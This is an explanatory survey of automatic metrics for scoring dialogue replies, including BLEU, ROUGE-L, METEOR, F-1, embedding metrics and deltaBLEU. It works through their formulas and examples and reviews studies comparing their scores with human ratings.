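# Automatic metrics for dialogue replies: how BLEU, RUBER, USR and UniEval work and where they fail

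## How automatic scores for replies are built and tested

An automatic dialogue metric scores replies in a conversation, in place of a human rater. Researchers use these metrics to compare chatbots, to choose between versions of a chatbot during development and, in some cases, to train one. The oldest metrics in common use came from machine translation and count the words that a reply shares with a human-written one. Later metrics use a neural network trained to judge replies, and the newest prompt a large language model for a score. Researchers test all of them by checking whether their scores agree with human ratings.

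### Conversation without a task

Some dialogue systems exist to get something done, which makes their success fairly easy to define. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, set out a framework for spoken systems of this kind and illustrated it with a train timetable service. They describe the task as a table of four items: departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. After each call, the evaluator compares the values that the caller and the system exchanged with the values that the scenario required. The measure of task success is the kappa statistic, which corrects agreement for chance:

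κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of values that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In the paper's hypothetical data, 79.5% of one system's values match and 7.9% would match by chance, so κ is 0.777.

A system can complete the task and still tire the caller by confirming every word. Walker and colleagues therefore score a system by its task success minus penalties, such as one for the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. They use linear regression to choose the weights that best predict users' answers to a satisfaction survey. In their worked example, with every quantity rescaled to standard units, success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. A developer can then estimate user satisfaction for new calls without another survey, though Walker and colleagues warn against using the same weights for other tasks.

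In open-ended conversation, such as two friends chatting about their evening, there is no set list of values to exchange and no answer key for what they say. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) credit PARADISE as perhaps the first learned evaluation function for dialogue, but point out that it needs measures of task completion and task complexity, which chat lacks. The remaining option is for a person to read the conversation and rate the reply.

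Human ratings are slow to collect. For one of the two datasets in *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) took 60 conversations, gathered six replies to each, and had three people answer six questions about every reply. That makes 6,480 judgements, all from dialogue researchers who had first done a trial round and met to settle the instructions. A developer testing fifty settings of a model cannot repeat this for each one, so developers usually leave human evaluation until the final version. Human ratings are also inconsistent. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, and that one person's scores can shift with mood, whereas a fixed formula returns the same number every time. The workshop's participants still considered people far more accurate,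 and wanted metrics to supplement human evaluation, not replace it.

### Reference replies and the one-to-many property

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) describes a metric as a function f(c, r, g) → s. The inputs are the context c, which is the conversation before the reply being scored, the system's reply r, and a reference reply g, which a person wrote for the same context and which is used for comparison. The output s is the score. Reference-based metrics need g, while reference-free metrics use only c and r, plus any facts that the system had to use.

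Comparing output with a reference makes sense in translation because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other. In dialogue, one context has many good replies, which may share neither words nor meaning. Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many property. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one friend asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a film. "Nah, let's do something active" and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" are both sensible replies. If the second is the reference, the first shares no words with it and gets no credit for overlap. Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would not help, because the two replies mean opposite things.

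If the friend had instead asked whether the other had heard of any good films recently, the remark about Turing would still fit, but the refusal would make no sense. The two replies are as similar to each other as before, so a metric that compares only the replies would give the same score.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) found in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* that overlap scores correlate weakly or not at all with human ratings of replies. More references per context would help, but Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that people have to write and check them. No practical number of references would cover every reasonable reply. Scoring without a reference avoids this problem, but Lowe and colleagues consider it significantly harder to infer a reply's quality from the context alone than to compare it with a known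 good reply.

Four technical ideas recur in the designs on both sides of this choice.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Let's do something active" contains three 2-grams, or bigrams: "let's do", "do something" and "something active". Overlap metrics count the n-grams that a reply shares with the reference.

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. An algorithm computes it from the words that tend to occur nearby in a large body of text, so "film" and "movie" get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space. The cosine equals 1 when the arrows point the same way.

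A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict missing or following words. BERT, which many dialogue metrics use, was trained on books and the English Wikipedia. Such a model produces embeddings that reflect the whole sentence and assigns probabilities to words. Metric designers use either of these outputs or train the model further to judge replies.

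Negative sampling is a way to train a scorer without human ratings. The designer pairs each context with its true reply and with a wrong one, usually a random line from another conversation, and trains the scorer to distinguish them. The resulting labels are free but rough. A random "Sounds good!" may suit the context even though it is labeled wrong, and most other random lines are so unrelated that the scorer can reject them by topic alone.

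### Correlating scores with ratings

Testing a metric is called meta-evaluation. Researchers collect replies of varied quality to the same contexts, ask people to rate them, score them with the metric, and compute the correlation between the ratings and the scores. Liu and colleagues, for example, used 20 contexts from each of two datasets, with five replies to each context. One reply was a random line from elsewhere and another was written by a person, which ensured that the ratings ranged from bad to good.

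Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For ratings x and scores y with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the replies matters. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation of the kind measured, and neither requires the metric to use the raters' scale. Take five replies:

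| Reply | Human rating | Metric score | Rank by rating | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

The metric reverses the order of B and C, so each has a rank difference of 1. Without ties, Spearman correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a reply's two ranks and n is the number of replies. This gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. For Pearson correlation, the mean rating is 3 and the mean score is 0.38. The products of the deviations add up to 1.70, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the ratings and 0.388 for the scores, so r = 1.70/√3.88, or about 0.86. The jump from 0.4 to 0.9 between D and E moves the points away from a straight line. If E had scored 0.5, Pearson would have risen to 0.90 and Spearman would not have changed.

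The choice of correlation coefficient can change which metric looks best. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, used 32 metrics to score text from several tasks, including Mehri and Eskenazi's dialogue data. They then ranked the metrics using twelve ways of computing correlation. No two gave quite the same ranking, and the rankings differed more when the methods grouped the scores differently than when only the coefficient changed.

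### Single replies and whole systems

For dialogue, the most important distinction is whether correlation is measured across replies or across systems. Turn-level correlation measures how well a metric's scores agree with human ratings of individual replies. For system-level correlation, the researcher averages the ratings and the scores over all of each system's replies, then correlates the averages. The two results can differ widely. Mehri and Eskenazi report a Spearman correlation of 0.42 at the turn level and 1.0 at the system level for the same metric on the same data, though they compared only a handful of systems. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) describes the same pattern as the common finding in machine translation.

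Averaging scores over each system's replies raises the correlation with human ratings because it reduces the variation specific to individual replies. Suppose each human rating is the sum of the system's general quality and a part specific to that reply, and the reply-specific part has nine times the variance of general quality. Suppose the metric's scores are made up the same way, but their reply-specific parts are unrelated to the raters'. Over single replies, the expected correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging over 60 replies per system divides the reply-specific variance by 60, from 9 to 0.15, and the correlation becomes 1/(1 + 0.15), or about 0.87, although the correlation over single replies is still 0.10.

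A developer choosing the better of two chatbots can therefore rely on averages, but one who wants to pick the best of several candidate replies, or to reward a system for each reply during training, needs the turn-level figure.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from reply to reply. If a metric scores long replies too highly, it will overrate a long-winded system however many replies are averaged. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe metrics as biased but less noisy than human averages, which are unbiased. In their translation data, the overlap metric BLEU and human ratings ranked the two systems differently in 14.1% of pairs. Bias accounted for 12.7 of those percentage points, and a larger test set would not have removed it.

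### Agreement between raters as a yardstick

A turn-level correlation of 0.42 is hard to interpret without knowing how well human raters agree. Mehri and Eskenazi correlated the overall ratings of each pair of raters and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 for Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about given facts, and 0.66 for PersonaChat, in which the speakers take on short invented profiles. Liu and colleagues found a much higher correlation, about 0.95, because they split 23 raters at random into two groups and correlated the groups' ratings. The median kappa between individual raters in the same study was about 0.55, but kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is not on the same scale as correlation.

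Groups agree more than individuals because an average cancels much of what is peculiar to each rater: a severe streak, a misreading, a dislike of exclamation marks. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, sets out for raters as well as for test questions, predicts the size of the effect. If two individual raters correlate at ρ, two averages of k raters each should correlate at

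ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, collected two separate rounds of ratings for 280 translations from Spanish, with 40 ratings per translation in each round. The formula closely matches their results when it starts from their figure for single ratings.

| Ratings averaged in each round | Correlation that Graham and colleagues observed | Spearman–Brown prediction |
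|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | (starting value) |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Applied in reverse, the formula suggests that if groups of 11 or 12 raters correlate at 0.95, individual raters correlate at roughly 0.62. The raters in Liu and colleagues' study were therefore probably no more consistent than those in Mehri and Eskenazi's.

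Because human ratings are noisy, even a metric that measured true quality exactly would have a correlation below 1 with a finite sample of them, as Wei and Jia note. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability, according to the attenuation formula that Ellis gives. Three raters who correlate pairwise at 0.72 produce an average with a reliability of about 0.89, so a perfect metric could reach about 0.94. If a metric's turn-level correlation is only 0.42, noise in those ratings explains little of the shortfall. With single ratings as noisy as those of Graham and colleagues, the maximum would drop to 0.64, which is much closer to 0.42.

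The highest correlation a metric can reach with human ratings also depends on what the raters are asked. On PersonaChat, the scores of Mehri and Eskenazi's raters correlated at 0.81 on whether a reply used the given fact, but at only 0.30 on whether it was understandable. Nearly all the replies were understandable, so the scores varied little, mainly over a few obscure references that only some raters knew. Even when three such ratings are averaged, the ceiling is about 0.75.

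## Word overlap with one reference reply: BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

The most direct way to compare a reply with a reference is to count the words they share. Dialogue researchers do this with BLEU and METEOR, which they borrowed from machine translation, and ROUGE, which they borrowed from the evaluation of summaries. Some also report F-1, which counts shared words regardless of order.

### How BLEU works

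Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. Its main component is precision, the share of a candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Liu and colleagues print a version of the cinema conversation in which John suggests seeing a film and his friend replies, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." That reply is the reference. Suppose a chatbot instead answers "nah i love that stuff", which makes no sense because it turns the film down while praising films.

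Without capitals and punctuation, the reply has five words and the reference has nine. Every word of the reply except "love" occurs in the reference, so its unigram precision is 4/5. Two of its four bigrams, "nah i" and "that stuff", also occur in the reference, so its bigram precision is 2/4.

Repeating a word from the reference can inflate plain precision. The reply "i i i i i" would score 5/5, because each of its words occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore credits an n-gram at most as many times as the reference contains it. The reference contains "i" once, so this reply has a clipped precision of 1/5. When there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

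BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for different n-gram lengths. For the chatbot's reply, the mean of the unigram and bigram precisions is √(4/5 × 2/4), or 0.632.

Precision also favours short candidates: the single word "nah" would have a perfect unigram precision. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP. It equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is

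BP = exp(1 − r/c)

where c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. With several references, r is the length closest to the candidate's, as Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) explain in *deltaBLEU*. In the example, BP is exp(1 − 9/5), or 0.449. Multiplying this by 0.632 gives a score of about 0.28.

In general, for n-grams of up to N words,

pₙ = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / Σ count in candidate

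BLEU-N = BP × exp((1/N) Σ ln pₙ)

The sums in pₙ run over the n-grams of length n, and the sum in BLEU-N runs over n from 1 to N. The example used BLEU-2, but the most common version is BLEU-4. The denominator of pₙ counts the candidate's n-grams, but the formula in Liu and colleagues' paper appears to divide by the reference's n-grams. That would give 4/9 for the single words in the example and measure recall, not precision.

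Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. The evaluator adds up the matches and the n-grams of all candidates before dividing, so a sentence without any long match has little effect on the score. But "Nah i love that stuff", scored on its own, gets a BLEU-4 of zero, because it shares no run of three words with the reference, which makes p₃ and therefore the geometric mean zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) warn in *METEOR* that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason. Many implementations use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with a small constant.

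### ROUGE-L, METEOR and F-1

BLEU does not directly measure recall, the share of the reference's words that the candidate covers. ROUGE was originally based on recall because it was designed to score summaries, which should cover the main content of a text. Dialogue researchers mostly use the variant ROUGE-L, which Lin (2004) defines in *ROUGE* using the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the candidate, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. ROUGE-L is a weighted harmonic mean of the two.

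ROUGE-L uses word order to distinguish sentences that have the same bigram overlap with a reference. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it. ROUGE-L gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.50, because their longest common subsequences with the four-word reference have three and two words, respectively.

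METEOR pairs up the words of the candidate and the reference, using each word at most once. It matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and then synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. From the matches it computes precision P and recall R and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR then makes a deduction if the matches are scattered. It groups the matched words into chunks, which are runs of words that stand next to each other in the same order in both texts. The final score is

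METEOR = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³)

The reply "nah i love that stuff" has four matches in two chunks, a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/9. Fmean is 0.465, and a deduction of about 6% lowers it to a final score of 0.44.

F-1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single words, with equal weights. It takes no account of order, stems or synonyms.

In Liu and colleagues' version of the conversation, a dialogue system accepts the invitation with "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The reply is sensible but shares no words with the reference, so the metrics rank it below the nonsensical reply.

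| Metric | "nah i love that stuff" | "oh sure heard the film about turing is out" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.28 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, equal weights | 0.57 | 0 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | 0 |
| F-1 | 0.57 | 0 |

Changing "hate" to "love" reverses the meaning of the sentence but costs it only one matching word.

### Borrowing a translation metric

Good translations resemble each other because they must convey the meaning of the same source sentence. Test sets may also have several references per sentence, and researchers mainly want to compare systems. Banerjee and Lavie tested BLEU and METEOR on seven Chinese–English systems, using 920 sentences with four references each. At the system level, BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, and METEOR had 0.96. Single-word recall alone reached 0.94, which supports their view that BLEU's brevity penalty is a poor substitute for recall. For single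 sentences, however, METEOR's correlation was only 0.33, so even in translation, word overlap was a weak guide to the quality of individual outputs.

Dialogue researchers began using these metrics when they adopted methods from machine translation. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) trained a translation system on Twitter to "translate" a post into a reply. Judges preferred its output to that of a system that retrieved existing replies, and in 15% of cases they preferred it to the reply a person had sent. Because the system treated replying as translation, BLEU was a natural score to report alongside the human evaluation. But Ritter and colleagues found replying harder than translating, partly because a post allows a wider range of replies than a sentence does translations.

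Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, kept BLEU and METEOR when they moved to neural networks, but retrieved replies from elsewhere in the data as extra references. They reported relative BLEU gains of up to 24% and called for a thorough study of automated metrics. Other researchers used BLEU with a single reference. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *Data-driven Natural Language Generation*, cite a survey in which up to 60% of research on generating text from data between 2012 and 2015 relied on automatic scores.

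### Overlap and human ratings in open conversation

Liu and colleagues carried out such a study in 2016. They used two datasets, one of small talk on Twitter and the other, the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, of technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. Each of the 20 contexts had five replies: a random line, a human-written reply, one retrieved by matching keywords, one retrieved with a neural network, and one composed by another neural network. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the others.

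They also tested three metrics that compare word embeddings, which might recognise a similar meaning in different words:

- Embedding average takes the mean of the embeddings of all words in each text and computes the cosine between the two means.
- Vector extrema also builds one list of numbers per text, but for each position in the list it takes the value furthest from zero among all the words. Common words occur in all sorts of contexts and tend to have values near zero, so rarer and more informative words dominate.
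- Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the cosines, once in each direction.

The correlations over the 100 replies in each dataset were as follows.

| Metric | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
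| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Noise in the ratings cannot explain figures this low, since ratings from the two halves of the raters correlated at about 0.95. No metric had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. Liu and colleagues suggest that good answers there depend on specific technical terms that the systems rarely produce, and that the range of possible answers may be wider.

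With only 100 replies, the correlations are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.17 to 0.52 for a correlation of 0.36, and about −0.16 to 0.23 for a correlation of 0.04. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the replies come from only 20 contexts. The study still gives good evidence that all nine metrics fall far short of human agreement, but little evidence that BLEU-2 is better than METEOR or that overlap has no value on Ubuntu.

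The figures for BLEU-4 are an artefact of smoothing. Only four replies scored above one in a billion, since hardly any shared four consecutive words with the reference. For the rest, the smoothing constant replaces the missing longer matches, so the scores differ only because of single words and bigrams. BLEU-4 therefore ranks the replies in nearly the same order as BLEU-2, which explains why their Spearman correlations are so close. But almost all the BLEU-4 scores are indistinguishable from zero, and the Pearson correlation falls from 0.39 for BLEU-2 to 0.14 for BLEU-4. Liu and colleagues recommend BLEU-2 if BLEU is used on dialogue, though they expect more non-zero scores in a larger test set.

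Even the BLEU-2 result depends heavily on words that carry little meaning. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words such as "the" from the Twitter replies, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation dropped from 0.36 to 0.20. Length also affects the scores. The researchers divided the replies into those close to the reference in length and those that differed by more than about six words. The average BLEU-1 score was 0.17 for the first group and 0.10 for the second, and the average METEOR score was 0.24 and 0.21. The raters gave the two groups almost the same average, 2.66 and 2.57.

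On thousands of Ubuntu replies, embedding average gave the neural retrieval system 0.65 and two keyword systems 0.54 and 0.57, with margins of error of only 0.003. The narrow margins show that the metric would give similar averages on new data, but not that it measures quality. On single Ubuntu replies, its correlation with the ratings was, if anything, negative. The averages might still put the systems in the right order, but Liu and colleagues did not compute system-level correlations, and with five sources of replies they could have learned little from them.

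One of their Twitter examples shows how embedding metrics can fail. A user says they have never felt more sad and, when asked why, says it is a long story. The reference reply offers to listen and ends with "youre welcome". A system's reply, "i know, i'm just so happy for you", got low scores from the raters but high scores from the embedding metrics. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the repeated "i" and to the closeness of "happy" and "welcome" in the embedding space. In another conversation, the reference thanks someone for information about a stadium's capacity, and the proposed reply is "makes sense. thanks!" The raters liked it, but the metrics gave it a low score because most of its words differ from those of the reference.

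Liu and colleagues conclude that averages of word embeddings roughly measure whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference. They expected better representations of whole sentences to help. BERTScore, a later metric, still matches single words but uses embeddings from BERT.

Another option is to stop comparing words and test whether a system can pick the real reply from a list. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) gave people and a neural network a context with five possible replies, one real and the others drawn at random from the same data. On Ubuntu conversations, volunteers with computing experience picked the real reply 84% of the time, the network 66%, and paid online workers without such experience 53%. Random guessing would score 20%. The test is easy to score and interpret, but it only measures how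 well a system chooses among given replies, so it cannot score a reply the system writes itself. Some of the supposedly wrong options may also fit the context.

### Scoring well with common words

A metric that counts shared words also gives credit for words that occur in almost any sentence. The creators of the Topical-Chat dataset used F-1 as their main automatic metric. Mehri and Eskenazi combined the dataset's ten most common tokens, including punctuation marks, into one string: ". i the , that a to it is of". Giving this string as the reply to every context earned an F-1 of 25.6 out of 100, which was 3.6 points higher than the score of the trained neural network that the dataset's creators had presented.

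The invented reference "yes , i heard that he wrote most of the songs on tour ." shows why the trick works. Six of its 14 tokens are in the string of ten, so precision is 6/10, recall is 6/14, and F-1 is 0.50. A real reply on the same subject, such as "no , which band was he in ?", shares only the comma and "he" with the reference and gets 0.18.

Metrics that consider word order penalize this string. None of its nine bigrams occurs in the invented reference, so BLEU-2 is zero without smoothing, and METEOR makes its maximum deduction of 50%. But because these metrics reward matching word order, they can also favor longer stock phrases such as "i do n't know", which put common words in a common order.

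F-1 is a weak metric even when no one is trying to exploit it. In the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi collected, its turn-level Spearman correlation with overall quality was 0.16 on Topical-Chat and 0.14 on PersonaChat. METEOR did better, with 0.34 and 0.25. On Topical-Chat, BLEU and ROUGE-L also did better than the embedding metrics (greedy matching, embedding average and vector extrema), which ranged from 0.17 to 0.20. On Twitter, the embedding metrics had done slightly better than METEOR and ROUGE-L. Comparing word embeddings is therefore not reliably better than comparing the words themselves.

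### Does overlap suit task-oriented systems?

Liu and colleagues limited their criticism to open conversation and suggested that BLEU might do better in constrained tasks. Many task-oriented systems first produce a dialogue act, a structured message such as inform(food=Chinese) that specifies what to say, and a separate component then turns it into a sentence. This resembles translation, because the dialogue act fixes the content and only the wording can vary. Two studies from 2017 tested this suggestion and reached different conclusions.

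*Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (Sharma, El Asri and colleagues, 2017) uses two sets of restaurant dialogues, DSTC2 and Restaurants. From each set, the researchers took 20 dialogue acts, each with a reference sentence and one sentence from each of four systems. Eighteen people rated how appropriate the sentences were, and the researchers excluded seven raters for low agreement. They conclude that automatic metrics agree better with human ratings in task-oriented dialogue than in open conversation, and they recommend METEOR over BLEU.

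In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) used 21 metrics to score 2,460 outputs of three systems on one dataset about hotels (SFHOTEL) and two about restaurants (BAGEL and SFREST). Three online workers rated each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. No metric reached even a moderate correlation with these ratings for any dataset, system or criterion. The highest correlation was 0.33, for the number of words in the sentence.

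The following table compares the Spearman correlations for single outputs with those from open conversation. The ratings are for appropriateness in the studies by Liu and Sharma, overall quality in Mehri and Eskenazi's, and informativeness in Novikova's. Of the ratings in Novikova's study, informativeness is the one that overlap metrics generally matched best.

| Dataset | Source | Outputs | BLEU-2 | METEOR | ROUGE |
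|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open conversation* | | | | | |
| Twitter | Liu and colleagues | 100 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ubuntu | Liu and colleagues | 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Topical-Chat | Mehri and Eskenazi | 300 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| PersonaChat | Mehri and Eskenazi | 240 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| *Sentences from dialogue acts* | | | | | |
| DSTC2 | Sharma and colleagues | 100 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
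| Restaurants | Sharma and colleagues | 100 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| BAGEL | Novikova and colleagues | 404 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SFHOTEL | Novikova and colleagues | 875 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| SFREST | Novikova and colleagues | 1,181 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The constrained task brings no clear advantage. METEOR's best result there, 0.35, is about the same as its result on Topical-Chat, and the two largest datasets have some of the lowest figures in the table.

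The more favourable results also have weaknesses. One in five of the sentences in Sharma and colleagues' study was the reference itself, which every metric scores as perfect, and this may have raised the correlations. Most sentences received the top rating of 5, so a few poor ones had a large influence on the ranking. This may be why METEOR, ROUGE-L and three embedding metrics, which work quite differently, all had Spearman correlations between 0.294 and 0.299 on DSTC2. BLEU's Spearman correlation on that dataset was negative but its Pearson correlation was positive, between 0.46 and 0.58, so these results are weak evidence either for or against BLEU.

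The task was also too easy to separate good systems from bad. On DSTC2, a program that picked a random training sentence with the same type of dialogue act scored 0.81 on BLEU-4, compared with 0.87 for the best neural network. Sharma and colleagues call for harder datasets.

Most of the outputs that Novikova and colleagues tested were also good. Their raters gave 79% of them a 5 or 6 for informativeness, and correlations tend to be low when most ratings are close together. Liu and colleagues chose replies that ranged from bad to good, so the correlations in the table are not strictly comparable. Disagreement between raters lowers the correlations further, especially on BAGEL, where the coefficient of agreement on informativeness was only 0.16. If that figure applies to single ratings, even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.6 there. On the other two datasets the corresponding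 limit is about 0.8, far above the roughly 0.1 that BLEU achieved.

Overlap scores correlated better with human ratings when the output was poor. Among outputs rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, the correlation was 0.49 for BLEU-2 and 0.50 for ROUGE, compared with 0.09 and 0.08 among the rest. The low-rated group is small, but the pattern makes sense because a sentence that omits the requested facts or repeats itself will usually miss the words of the reference, while good sentences can differ from it for harmless reasons. Novikova and colleagues therefore suggest using the metrics to find cases where a system performs poorly.

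A good sentence can still get a low score. For a dialogue act about a hotel with internet access, one system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", while the reference was "the donatello has internet". Raters gave the sentence a 6, but the overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4. Another system wrote "a restaurant on the riverside called located at the riverside and at is", which raters gave a 1 and the overlap metrics an average of 2.4. As in the cinema example, the worse sentence scored higher because it reused more of the reference's words, even though here the dialogue act had fixed the content in advance.

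Novikova and colleagues do describe the metrics as reliable for comparing whole systems, but their evidence is thin because each of the three datasets allowed only one comparison between two systems. Overlap scores and average informativeness ratings were higher for the same system in all three comparisons, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Overlap scores and average quality ratings agreed only for SFHOTEL, where the two systems' average quality ratings differed by 0.01.

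The studies also give conflicting evidence on how many references a test set needs. Sharma and colleagues attribute BLEU's better Spearman correlation on Restaurants than on DSTC2 to the number of references per dialogue act, which is two in Restaurants and one in DSTC2. But METEOR and ROUGE-L did tolerably on DSTC2 with a single reference. In Novikova and colleagues' data, overlap metrics worked better on BAGEL, which has two references per dialogue act, than on the other datasets, which average more than five. They suspect that with so many references almost any output matches one, and suggest weighting each reference by its quality.

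## More references and similarity of meaning: deltaBLEU and BERTScore

Two years earlier, Galley and colleagues had built deltaBLEU, a metric for conversation that weights references by quality. They tried to fix word overlap by supplying more replies to compare with. The other common fix, as in BERTScore, is to compare meanings instead of words.

### Rated references: deltaBLEU

A recorded conversation contains only one reply at each point, and long contexts almost never recur word for word, so extra references have to come from elsewhere. For each of 2,114 test exchanges, Galley and colleagues searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for the 15 whose message and reply were most similar to the original pair, and used their replies as references. They also added the original message itself as a reply. Five online workers rated how well each reply suited its new context, and the researchers rescaled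 the ratings to weights from −1 to +1.

The weights change BLEU's n-gram precision. An n-gram that occurs in several references gets the weight of the best one, and an n-gram that occurs only in badly rated references counts against the candidate:

pₙ = Σ max[w × min(count in candidate, count in reference)] / Σ max[w × count in candidate]

Here w is a reference's weight, and the sums run over the candidate's n-grams. The numerator takes the maximum over the references that contain the n-gram, and the denominator takes it over all references. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary BLEU.

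In one of the paper's examples, someone says that thunder is scarier outdoors and gets the answer "play in the rain". The original next reply, from a person who loves listening to thunder, has a weight of 0.9. Four other references have weights between 0.1 and 0.5. The last, "ohh i love that song", comes from an exchange about music and has a weight of −0.2.

Suppose these six are the only references and a chatbot produces exactly "ohh i love that song". Its BLEU-2 score is 1. For deltaBLEU, "i" and "love" count 0.9 each because they also occur in the original reply, but the other three words count −0.2 each. Unigram precision is (1.8 − 0.6)/(5 × 0.9), or 0.27. Of the four bigrams, only "i love" occurs in a good reference, so bigram precision is (0.9 − 0.6)/(4 × 0.9), or 0.08. The deltaBLEU score is about 0.15.

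To test the metric, the researchers compared pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies. They correlated the difference in the two systems' average ratings with the difference in their metric scores.

| References | BLEU, Spearman | deltaBLEU, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| Only those with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.343 | 0.405 |
| All | 0.318 | 0.484 |

Adding poor references hurts BLEU, which treats all references as equally good, but helps deltaBLEU. The figures are weak evidence about single replies, because averaging over 100 replies raises the correlation. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021) point out in *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* that the correlation was below 0.1 at the turn level. They also consider deltaBLEU impractical for large test sets, because people have to rate a set of references for every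 context.

The references with negative weights contributed little. Galley and colleagues note that most of the borrowed replies had positive ratings, and suggest that random replies might be more useful as negative examples. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) tested deltaBLEU with random negatives. Annotators wrote five valid replies to each of 19,071 contexts, and the metrics had to distinguish valid replies from random lines. DeltaBLEU used four other valid replies with a weight of +1 and four random lines with a weight of −1. It was right 64.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary BLEU-2, with only the four valid replies, reached 68.7%. All the valid references had the same weight, so this did not test graded ratings, but the random negatives evidently did not help,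 because a word that appears in an unrelated line may still belong in the reply.

### Four more replies per context

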